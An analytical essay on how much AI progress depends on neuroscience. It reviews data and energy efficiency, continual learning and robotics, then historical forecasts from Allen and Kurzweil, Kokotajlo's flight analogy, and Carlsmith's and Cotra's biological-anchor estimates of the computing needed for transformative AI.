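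The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one, and the organisers test them on grammar and language understanding. In the first year, the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The winners had changed the transformer's architecture, for example by having each layer learn which earlier layers to draw on. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood learning by presenting simple text before difficult text, but this mostly failed. In the second year, no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, and models that used more computation generally scored higher.

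These models know far less than a teenager and converse far less well, so BabyLM shows only that a machine can learn much of a language's grammar from a child's quantity of text. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried to imitate childhood more directly. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years, along with the words spoken in the video. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It matched words to objects without built-in knowledge of language, though a two-year-old does much more with words.

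General engineering methods also reduce the amount of data needed for training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues made repeated passes over 200 million tokens, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, and combined the predictions of several networks. They estimated that, with enough computation, the combined methods would match standard training on about five times as much data.

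The data gap therefore makes AI more expensive to build where text is plentiful, but doesn't prevent it. The gap matters more where examples are scarce, as in robotics or an unusual job. Even there, a model already trained on a lot of data can learn quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Energy: a 20-watt brain and a data centre

The white paper compares the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours it took to train GPT-3. The first figure is a rate of energy use and the second is a total. Running a brain for 20 years takes about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training GPT-3 used almost 300 times as much. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours of chip time, on chips rated at up to 700 watts each. That is up to 21,600 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, or enough to run about 6,000 brains for 20 years.

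However, a model needs training only once, and everyone can then use copies of it, whereas each brain has to learn for itself. Llama's training energy, divided among ten million users, comes to about 2.2 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in four and a half days.

AI can even use less energy than a person to answer a question. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so someone who spent ten minutes writing the same answer would use about 14 times as much, counting only the brain. But that figure is for a typical short request. On difficult, unfamiliar tasks, the brain is still far more efficient, as the cost of Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, $340 per game, suggests.

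Zador and colleagues attribute the brain's efficiency partly to how rarely its neurons fire. Firing an impulse uses several orders of magnitude more energy than staying silent, and even very active neurons are silent at least 90% of the time. Engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips that communicate in similar impulses. But Zador and colleagues concede that these chips are hard to train and much less useful than ordinary ones, and that nobody had found a "killer application" for them.

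Most energy savings have come from elsewhere. Google said the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year and attributed the drop to more efficient models, software and hardware. Some of the methods, such as running only part of a network for each token, resemble the brain's sparse activity, but their designers did not need recordings from neurons to develop them.

AI needs more energy-efficient computation. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) point to the vast and growing amounts of electricity and water that AI facilities consume. Brain-like chips could matter most in robots and other battery-powered devices. In a data centre, high energy use limits how many copies of an AGI a company can afford to run, but it does not stop the company from building one.

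### Learning without forgetting

The roadmap contrasts a doctor, who improves with every patient, with a medical AI that stops learning when its training ends. If developers simply train a network further on new material, it tends to lose old skills, because the same weights store both the old skills and the new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

According to one influential theory, the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by dividing the work between the hippocampus and the cortex. The hippocampus quickly stores individual events and later replays them, especially during sleep, to the cortex, which slowly learns general patterns. Zador and colleagues regard searchable documents and longer inputs as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning."

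Neuroscience did inspire one well-known remedy. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, which they compared to the way synapses become more stable after learning. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

Total error = new error + (λ/2) × Σ F × (w − w*)²

Here w* is a weight's value after the old task, w is its current value, and F estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly the network protects old skills, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights. Suppose λ is 1 and training would move two weights by 0.2 each. If F is 10 for the first, the penalty for moving it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2. If F is 0.1 for the second, the penalty is only 0.002. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing weights that the old task hardly uses.

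For large language models, developers have found simpler methods. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models on new text while adjusting the size of the weight changes and mixing in some of the old text. The resulting models matched ones retrained from scratch on all the text. Mixing in old text resembles the hippocampus's replay, but, as with the Atari system, the resemblance does not show that anyone needed neuroscience to think of it. The method also trains models in large batches rather than continuously, as a doctor learns.

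Jessy Lin and colleagues came closer to that in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and changed only those that a new fact activated unusually strongly. For the same amount of new learning, scores on older factual questions fell by 89% when they updated the whole model and by 11% with the new method. They chose the slots using a formula from document search that picks out words common in one text but rare elsewhere. Some researchers still take ideas from the brain. In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a design whose parts update at different speeds, and explicitly compared it with the brain's many rhythms.

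Of the four gaps, this one is the most likely to block AGI. The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues requires lasting memories, but under an economic definition, good notes and frequent retraining might be enough. Nobody has shown that a model can learn a job over a year the way a person does, so a discovery about how the brain stores memories could still matter.

The roadmap also blames the missing memory for AI's confident errors, claiming that a model has no internal signal when it lacks knowledge. This is overstated, since *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that large models could often estimate whether they knew an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can reduce such errors without a new theory of memory.

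### Physical skill

According to the roadmap, AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes, and no system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Real objects slip and break, sensors give incomplete information, and a robot can't start again after a mistake. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, far more than most robot hands have.

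Robots have improved since then. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a setting much more predictable than a kitchen, and one failure in 25 attempts would be too many for most factories.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of handling real objects. Still, these models were not built for robots, and the white paper had described AI as far from animal-level control of a body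 "even in simulation".

Neither test covers cooking an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The company Physical Intelligence came closer in 2025. Its π0.5 model controlled robots that put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although they often made mistakes. The model had learned from many kinds of robot, from pictures and text on the web, and from people's spoken instructions.

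Some of this work resembles what NeuroAI researchers recommend. Helix, a system that the robotics company Figure introduced in 2025, has a slow network that interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and a fast one that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure calls them System 2 and System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking. But control engineers were already nesting fast control loops inside slower ones, and the names came from psychology, not from studies of motor circuits.

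A lasting lack of physical skill would block AGI only under definitions that include physical work. The main remedies so far are large pretrained models, more data from robots, and practice in simulation. Better bodies and a richer sense of touch may also prove essential, and biology could well guide engineers in designing them. Engineers would then mostly need to study hands, skin and muscles, with less need to understand the brain.

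### The dispute over influence

In October 2026, Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, published a citation analysis of how much AI and neuroscience still exchange. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he reports that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He concludes that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

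DeepLabCut, software that tracks animals' movements, is an example of what Duarte means by a tool. Another essay in The Transmitter points out that researchers often don't count such software as NeuroAI, because biologists use AI in much the same way to study proteins. A neuroscience paper may therefore cite an AI program only because its authors needed to analyse some videos.

Two commentaries, both summarised in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* listings, challenge Duarte's reading. Stachenfeld argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in today's AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. Her first point is compatible with Christiano's trend. If such papers tripled from 1,000 to 3,000 a year while all AI papers rose from 20,000 to 200,000, their share would fall from 5% to 1.5%. The parallels in her second point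 do not show where the design ideas came from.

The other commentary proposes tracing influence through the people who carried ideas between the fields, because citations may underestimate it. Demis Hassabis, for example, took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, and reference lists don't record everything he learned from it. Researchers also stop citing ideas that everyone knows. Few papers on language models cite McCulloch and Pitts, although every model uses artificial neurons descended from theirs.

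Citations can also exaggerate influence, when researchers mention the brain to introduce a method they developed for other reasons. Tracing researchers' careers can mislead in the same way. Rumelhart was a psychologist who wanted to explain the mind, but on Jordan's account his group's networks became powerful after he stopped requiring them to learn as a brain might. Counting him as someone who brought brain science into AI would overlook that change. To establish influence, historians need to know what a designer would have done without the neuroscience, and neither citations nor careers show that directly.

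David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, is one of these carriers and a co-author of the white paper. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) presents the outlook from its interview with him: AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. This fits the evidence better than the stronger claim in an earlier podcast episode, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, which was billed as a discussion with him of why studying the brain may be the only way past AI's limitations.

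A participant in MICrONS, a large brain-mapping project, has questioned whether new experiments help AI at all. The project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex to advance machine intelligence, hence its full name, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. In slides published by the National Academies, the participant asks why it did not have a bigger impact on AI, and distinguishes brain-inspired ideas, which engineers can test cheaply on a computer, from expensive experiments on real brains. Engineers could keep using brain-inspired ideas for years even if the experiments slowed down.

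## Allen and Kurzweil in 2011: a forecast that depended on understanding the brain

If AI depends on brain research, a forecaster can predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when scientists will understand the brain. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and inventor Ray Kurzweil both reasoned partly in this way in October 2011. Allen thought brain science was moving too slowly for machines to overtake people by 2045, while Kurzweil thought it was moving fast enough.

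Fifteen years later, Allen looks more accurate about neuroscience and Kurzweil about AI. AI advanced mainly through software that engineers built without a theory of the brain, an approach Allen had thought unlikely to work in time. His forecast could still come true, since 2045 is 19 years away, but his main reason for it is now much weaker.

### Three ways to get the software

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would far exceed human abilities. He based the date on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in MIT Technology Review with *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011). They objected that such laws only describe past trends and "will work until they don't". They also argued that running existing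 software on faster computers would not be enough to reach the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as powerful hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create an equivalent from scratch.
3. Detailed understanding is unlikely by 2045, because it would require a massive acceleration in brain science.
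4. Duplication is unlikely by 2045, because even a good scan does not show how the parts behave.
5. Creating an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI research is far from doing so and is not speeding up exponentially.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Even if each of the three routes is unlikely to succeed, there may be a good chance that at least one will. If each had a 20% chance of success and they were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The argument is much stronger if the routes tend to fail together, and Allen and Greaves gave a reason to expect this. In a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". On that view, people building AI from scratch have to wait for much the same science as people studying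 the brain.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected brain science to get harder as it advanced. They called this effect the complexity brake: the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, so an engineer needs to understand only one of them. In the brain, they argued, evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually, so an explanation of one circuit may not apply to another.

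Christof Koch, the chief scientist of Allen's brain institute, made a similar case in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012). Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains his calculation, which used Bell numbers. A Bell number is the number of ways to divide a set of parts into groups. There are 5 ways to divide three parts and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Koch estimated that probing all possible interactions among the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take around 10 million years, even if the technology improved as fast as computer chips had.

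Koch also suggested a way around this. Suppose ten parts form two modules of five, and each module acts as a unit. There are 52 ways to divide each module and 2 ways to group the modules, for a total of 106 possibilities instead of 115,975. Nobody yet knows how far the brain divides into such modules. The estimate of 10 million years applies only if scientists test every combination, which they rarely do.

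The complexity brake is not a law either. The economist Arnold Kling, who quoted the passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the brake applied equally to cancer and macroeconomics, but one of his readers replied that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. A good theory might similarly simplify the brain, though nobody can predict when one will appear.

### Kurzweil's reply and the genome argument

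Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on October 19. *Kurzweil responds* (2011) opens with the complaint that Allen did not appear to have read Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology eventually stops improving, but argued that engineers then look harder for a replacement. In the 1950s, for example, they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, so they moved to transistors.

Speech recognition later followed this pattern. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella had cited it as a technology with diminishing returns, in which each small gain in accuracy took more effort than the last. Within a few years, deep networks had cut error rates sharply. The earlier method had caused the slowdown, and engineers ended it without first working out how the brain understands speech. This does not guarantee that a new method will overcome the next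 slowdown.

Kurzweil's most original argument was that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. If every circuit had its own design, he wrote, describing the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome has about 3.2 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 800 million bytes in all. Much of the genome is repetitive, and in 2010 Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. (He had earlier put it at 23 million, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*.) The brain has about 2 million connections for each of those 50 million bytes, so Kurzweil concluded, as Zador and colleagues later did, that the genome cannot list the connections one by one. He inferred that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, and thought the cortex contained about a billion copies of a basic pattern recogniser.

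Biologists had already criticised an earlier version of this argument. Myers (2010) argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the genome is more like a seed than a blueprint, and that development adds information to it. Novella gave the examples of the visual cortex, which needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas, which need exposure to language. He also pointed out that a repeated module can have a different and meaningful pattern of connections each time.

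Kurzweil answered the point about experience by saying that AI systems can learn from experience too. Deep learning has since supported him on this by showing that a compact design can lead to broad abilities. The code that defines and trains a large language model is short, while the trained weights can fill hundreds of billions of bytes, and nearly all of their content comes from data.

But a compact design may be hard to discover. An encryption key can be only 16 bytes long, yet nobody could find it by trying every possibility. The genome also works only inside a cell, where chemistry plays a large part in turning the instructions into tissue, so scientists can't tell what the instructions build just by reading them. The genome argument is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has a separate design, but it provides very little basis for estimating how long scientists will take to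 understand the brain, which was the question in dispute.

Kurzweil wanted to find out what the brain's modules do and use the results to speed up AI. He did not propose to copy a brain neuron by neuron. His passing remark that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions" turned out to be a better guide to the next fifteen years than the genome argument.

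### How the premises have held up

Allen and Greaves were right that progress depends on software as well as hardware, as the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks showed. But they treated the two as more separate than they are in deep learning. Training uses computing power to find the weights that determine a network's behavior, so a faster computer can produce better software as well as run old software faster.

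Allen and Greaves may well have been right that progress in understanding the brain would be slow. Neuroscientists have much more data than they had in 2011, but they still disagree about what dopamine signals mean and how the cortex learns. Kurzweil had predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain's basic functions by 2030. That now looks unlikely, although Novella noted that "basic functions" was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at almost any point. It is harder to judge whether the work becomes more difficult as knowledge grows. AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of progress in either brain science or AI, and without one nobody can say how far a slow field will get by a given date.

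Nobody has duplicated a human brain. Within days of Allen and Greaves's article, Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that duplicating a brain did not require understanding it, because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, as quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Cannon was right that engineers could build powerful systems they did not understand, but they did it by training networks rather than scanning brains.

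**Building AI from scratch** is the route that has moved fastest. Allen and Greaves illustrated AI's weakness with medical programs that contained detailed knowledge of the body but could not deduce that a tightrope walker must have good balance. A commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that once AI could make this inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Chatbots now make it easily. Allen and Greaves also complained that a chess program could not use its skill in other games, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

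None of this required "a prior scientific understanding" of human cognition, so Allen and Greaves were wrong to make it a condition for advanced software in general. They could make the narrower claim that the abilities AI still lacks require such an understanding. Lasting memory is the most plausible example of such an ability, but the 2011 article gives no particular reason to think engineers will fail there after succeeding elsewhere.

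The forecast is still unresolved. The article was about the singularity, which requires more than the human-level AI in AI Impacts' reconstruction. Machines could match people in all areas in 2035 and still not far surpass them by 2045. In that case, Allen and Greaves would have been right to doubt Kurzweil's date, though mostly for the wrong reason.

### Byrnes on copying only the learning algorithm

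Allen and Greaves treated understanding the brain as a single very large task. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks engineers need only a small part of that understanding. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (Byrnes, 2022), he called understanding the brain well enough to build a similar AI "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain completely. He compared the easier task to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which an engineer can do without being able to explain what the trained weights do.

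One of Byrnes's examples is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm. Biologists have found its workings extremely complicated, but an engineer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of code. He argues that the same holds for anything useful that a brain circuit does, because its function has to be much simpler than its mechanism. In humans, he thinks the cortex mostly runs a general learning algorithm, while older areas, such as the brainstem, contain a large number of specific instincts. Engineers would need the learning algorithm but could leave out most of the instincts. (He does think that studying the social instincts would help to make such an AI safe.)

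If Byrnes is right, the complexity brake mainly slows the study of details that engineers can ignore. In Marr's terms, engineers need to know the algorithm but not how the brain physically implements it. But Byrnes's argument depends on the cortex learning nearly everything from scratch, and many evolutionary psychologists believe that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Engineers would also struggle to tell which details they can ignore before anyone knows the algorithm.

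Nobody has yet built an AGI this way, so the argument is untested. Byrnes expects brain-like AI that surpasses people within 5 to 25 years, but says it could easily come earlier or later than that. Unlike the engineers who built language models, he relies on neuroscience. A slowdown in working out how the cortex learns would affect his plan, but a slowdown in mapping cells and connections would hardly matter.

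### What aircraft suggest about AI

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects more broadly to arguments like Allen's. He argues that the brain's complexity and mystery are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution produces complicated designs even when a simple one would do. The brain had to stay small and use little energy, and natural selection could refine it across millions of animals over millions of generations. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a brain does, the brain would still look as complicated.

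To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a simple design would be enough for powerful AI. They also think the chance that evolution would have produced a complicated brain is 95% if a simple design is enough and 99% if it isn't. Learning that the brain is complicated then lowers their estimate from 50% only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.495), or about 49%.

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. Nineteenth-century sceptics could have listed many things nobody understood about birds, such as how they soared without flapping. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures on the power and weight of historical engines, and found that people achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concluded that engines determined the decade of the first powered flight, and that insight and experiment determined who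 achieved it.

Kokotajlo thinks an argument based on the brain can be sound, but only if it shows that AI needs a particular property of the brain and that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon after they have enough computing power. Allen and Greaves claimed that AI needed an understanding of cognition, but they supported this mostly by describing how complicated cognition is. The more recent essay *Why Brains Beat AI*, a response to Kokotajlo's own forecasts, cites the brain's complexity, plasticity and social learning. Those may be real advantages, but they imply a slower timeline only if AI needs them and cannot soon acquire them.

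The flight analogy has limits, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* describes how the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped to develop simple models of lift, and tested the models in wind tunnels. The history of flight therefore also supports Byrnes, who wants to take principles from nature without copying details such as feathers. Engine power was also not sufficient for flight. Kokotajlo imagined a crude craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity to argue that strong engines make clever design unnecessary, but he later accepted that the low centre of gravity would not have kept it stable.

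The success of flight may also be unrepresentative. The sun runs on nuclear fusion, and physicists have long known which temperatures and pressures matter, but decades of work have not produced a commercial fusion power plant. Flight may have been an unusually easy problem, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once.

The biggest difference is what counts as success. An aircraft only has to fly, not land on a branch, live on berries or repair its own wings, and engineers still cannot build a machine that does everything a bird does. The comparison is reasonable for Kokotajlo's subject, transformative AI, which has to change the world but does not have to match people at everything. It is much weaker for AGI, because a machine could transform the economy and still lack an ability that AGI requires, such as lasting memory.

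The counterpart of engine power in AI is also less clear. The physics of lift explains why power and weight matter for flight, but there is no comparable theory of how much computation intelligence requires. Kokotajlo's candidates are network size and training time, and his milestone is a network as large as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime. To predict when that milestone will be reached, a forecaster first has to estimate how much computing a brain does.

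## Biological anchors: forecasts that use the brain only to estimate computing needs

A forecaster can estimate how much computing a brain does without knowing what it computes, just as eighteenth-century engineers measured the power of a horse without understanding its muscles. This estimate is the only number the forecaster needs from brain science, so there is no need to wait for a theory of thought. If AI needs roughly as much computing as a brain, the forecaster can use the trend in computer prices to estimate when that much computing will be affordable.

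Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best known, put the most likely date at around 2050. That now looks late, mainly because engineers improved their methods much faster than she assumed. Her figures for the brain mattered less, because if affordable computing grows tenfold every two years, an error of a factor of 1,000 in how much AI needs moves the date by only six years. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore has little effect on such a forecast. However, the forecast assumes that computing is the main thing AI lacks, and the brain figures cannot show whether that is true.

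### Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing needs from the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of the rest of the brain. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to match the retina, and multiplied by 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it earlier, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010.

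In 2005, Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ operations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. A $10,000 chip performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2020, so the price of computing was roughly 1,000 times higher than he expected.

Both men knew that a fast computer also needs the right software. Training can now produce that software, but it takes far more computation than running the trained system. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of a network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A machine at Moravec's 10¹³ operations per second would have taken about 950 years to train GPT-3.

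### Carlsmith's range for the brain

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his report and compared four ways to estimate the computing power that would match a brain:

- **Counting signals:** The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Modelling the effect of a signal might take 1 to 100 operations. The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷.
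- **Scaling up from one part:** This is Moravec's method, applied to the retina or the visual cortex.
- **Physical limits:** At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which limits its computing if every operation erases at least one bit.
- **Communication:** The amount of information that nerve fibres can carry also says something about how much the brain computes. Carlsmith only sketches this method.

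He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. He did not present 10¹⁵ as a minimum for AI, since a more efficient program might need fewer operations, and he did not assume that neurons do arithmetic.

The range is wide partly because experts start from different assumptions. Some assume that a simple model of the neuron is enough until evidence shows that more detail matters, while others assume that all the biology matters until evidence shows that some of it can be left out. Neither group can easily refute the other, because nobody knows what most brain circuits are computing.

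### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drew on Carlsmith's work in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's guide to her forecasting model, she asked when a developer could afford to train a single AI model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As in Kokotajlo's comparison with aircraft, the standard is impact, not whether a system matches people at everything.

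She estimates how many operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and projects when someone could pay for them.

**The lifetime anchor** treats growing up as the brain's training. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra thought this was too low, because GPT-3 had already processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading without becoming transformative. She also cited a comparison that found human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. So she raised the figure about 1,000-fold, then gave less weight to amounts so small that some company would probably have tried them already. Her median was about 10²⁸.

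**The evolution anchor** counts the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing roughly 10,000 operations per second, like a nematode worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 10⁴¹ operations. This count excludes the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. In the criticisms collected for *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor*, estimates of that computing range from a negligible addition to enough to bring the total to 10⁶⁰ operations.

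**The three neural-network anchors** carry most of the weight. They assume a model that runs at 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. The formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much as a person does in one second. D is the number of examples it needs, which grows with the number of weights, and the median estimate is about 22 trillion. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for learning to run a company.

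Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and used separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons. The short range runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 32 seconds. Using that midpoint gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ operations. The medium horizon is 1,000 times longer than the short one, and the long horizon is 1,000 times longer than the medium one.

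**The genome anchor** uses the same running speed but only 750 million weights, one for each byte of the human genome. It keeps the long horizon because a genome's evolutionary success depends on an organism's whole life. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design such a compact network, since they might first have to learn how genes specify a brain. Of the six anchors, this one comes closest to requiring new discoveries in biology.

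| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement, and she said that other people could reasonably choose different ones.

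### From operations to a date

In 2021 nobody could afford most of these training runs. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a brain, on tasks where each attempt took days to months, would cost around a million trillion dollars.

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. After a rapid rise to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed roughly every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply the computation a developer can afford, adjusted to 2020 algorithms, by about 2.5 a year.

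The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She made the change because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, had come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected, not because of any discovery about the brain.

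### How an error about the brain moves the date

Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁶ operations in 2025, a transformative model requires 10³⁴, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every two years. Eight tenfold increases take 16 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2041. If it requires 1,000 times as many operations, three more increases add six years, and the date becomes 2047.

| Yearly growth in affordable computing, counting better methods | Delay from a 1,000-fold error |
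|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's trends after 2025) | 7.5 years |
| 3.2-fold (tenfold every two years) | 6 years |
| 10.7-fold (a later estimate of actual growth) | 2.9 years |

An error about the brain's speed matters more than this in the neural-network anchors, because a faster brain implies a model with more weights, which needs more training examples. In Cotra's formula, the number of examples grows as the 0.8 power of the number of weights, so a brain ten times faster implies 10 × 10⁰·⁸, or about 63, times as much training computation. If the true speed were at the top of Carlsmith's main range, 100 times his central figure, the training estimate would be too low by a factor of about 4,000. With tenfold growth every two years, correcting that error would add about seven years to the forecast.

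The calculation works only while the amount of affordable computing power keeps growing. Cotra expected the price of computation to stop falling after another millionfold improvement, and she capped spending in her forecast, so for the highest anchors the same error could push the date past the end of the century.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a dialogue with Moravec and other forecasters. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first of these from a trend. He illustrated the problem with an invented law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if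 the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

Yudkowsky also argued that brains and chips compute too differently for their operation counts to be directly comparable. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives or does in a moment takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by performing an enormous number of operations at once. A chip that performs 1,000 operations one after another can imitate 1,000 simultaneous ones, but the reverse is often impossible, because later steps may need the results of earlier ones. Precise transistors can also imitate noisy synapses more efficiently than synapses can imitate transistors. He was therefore confident that a good enough design would need fewer operations than a brain uses.

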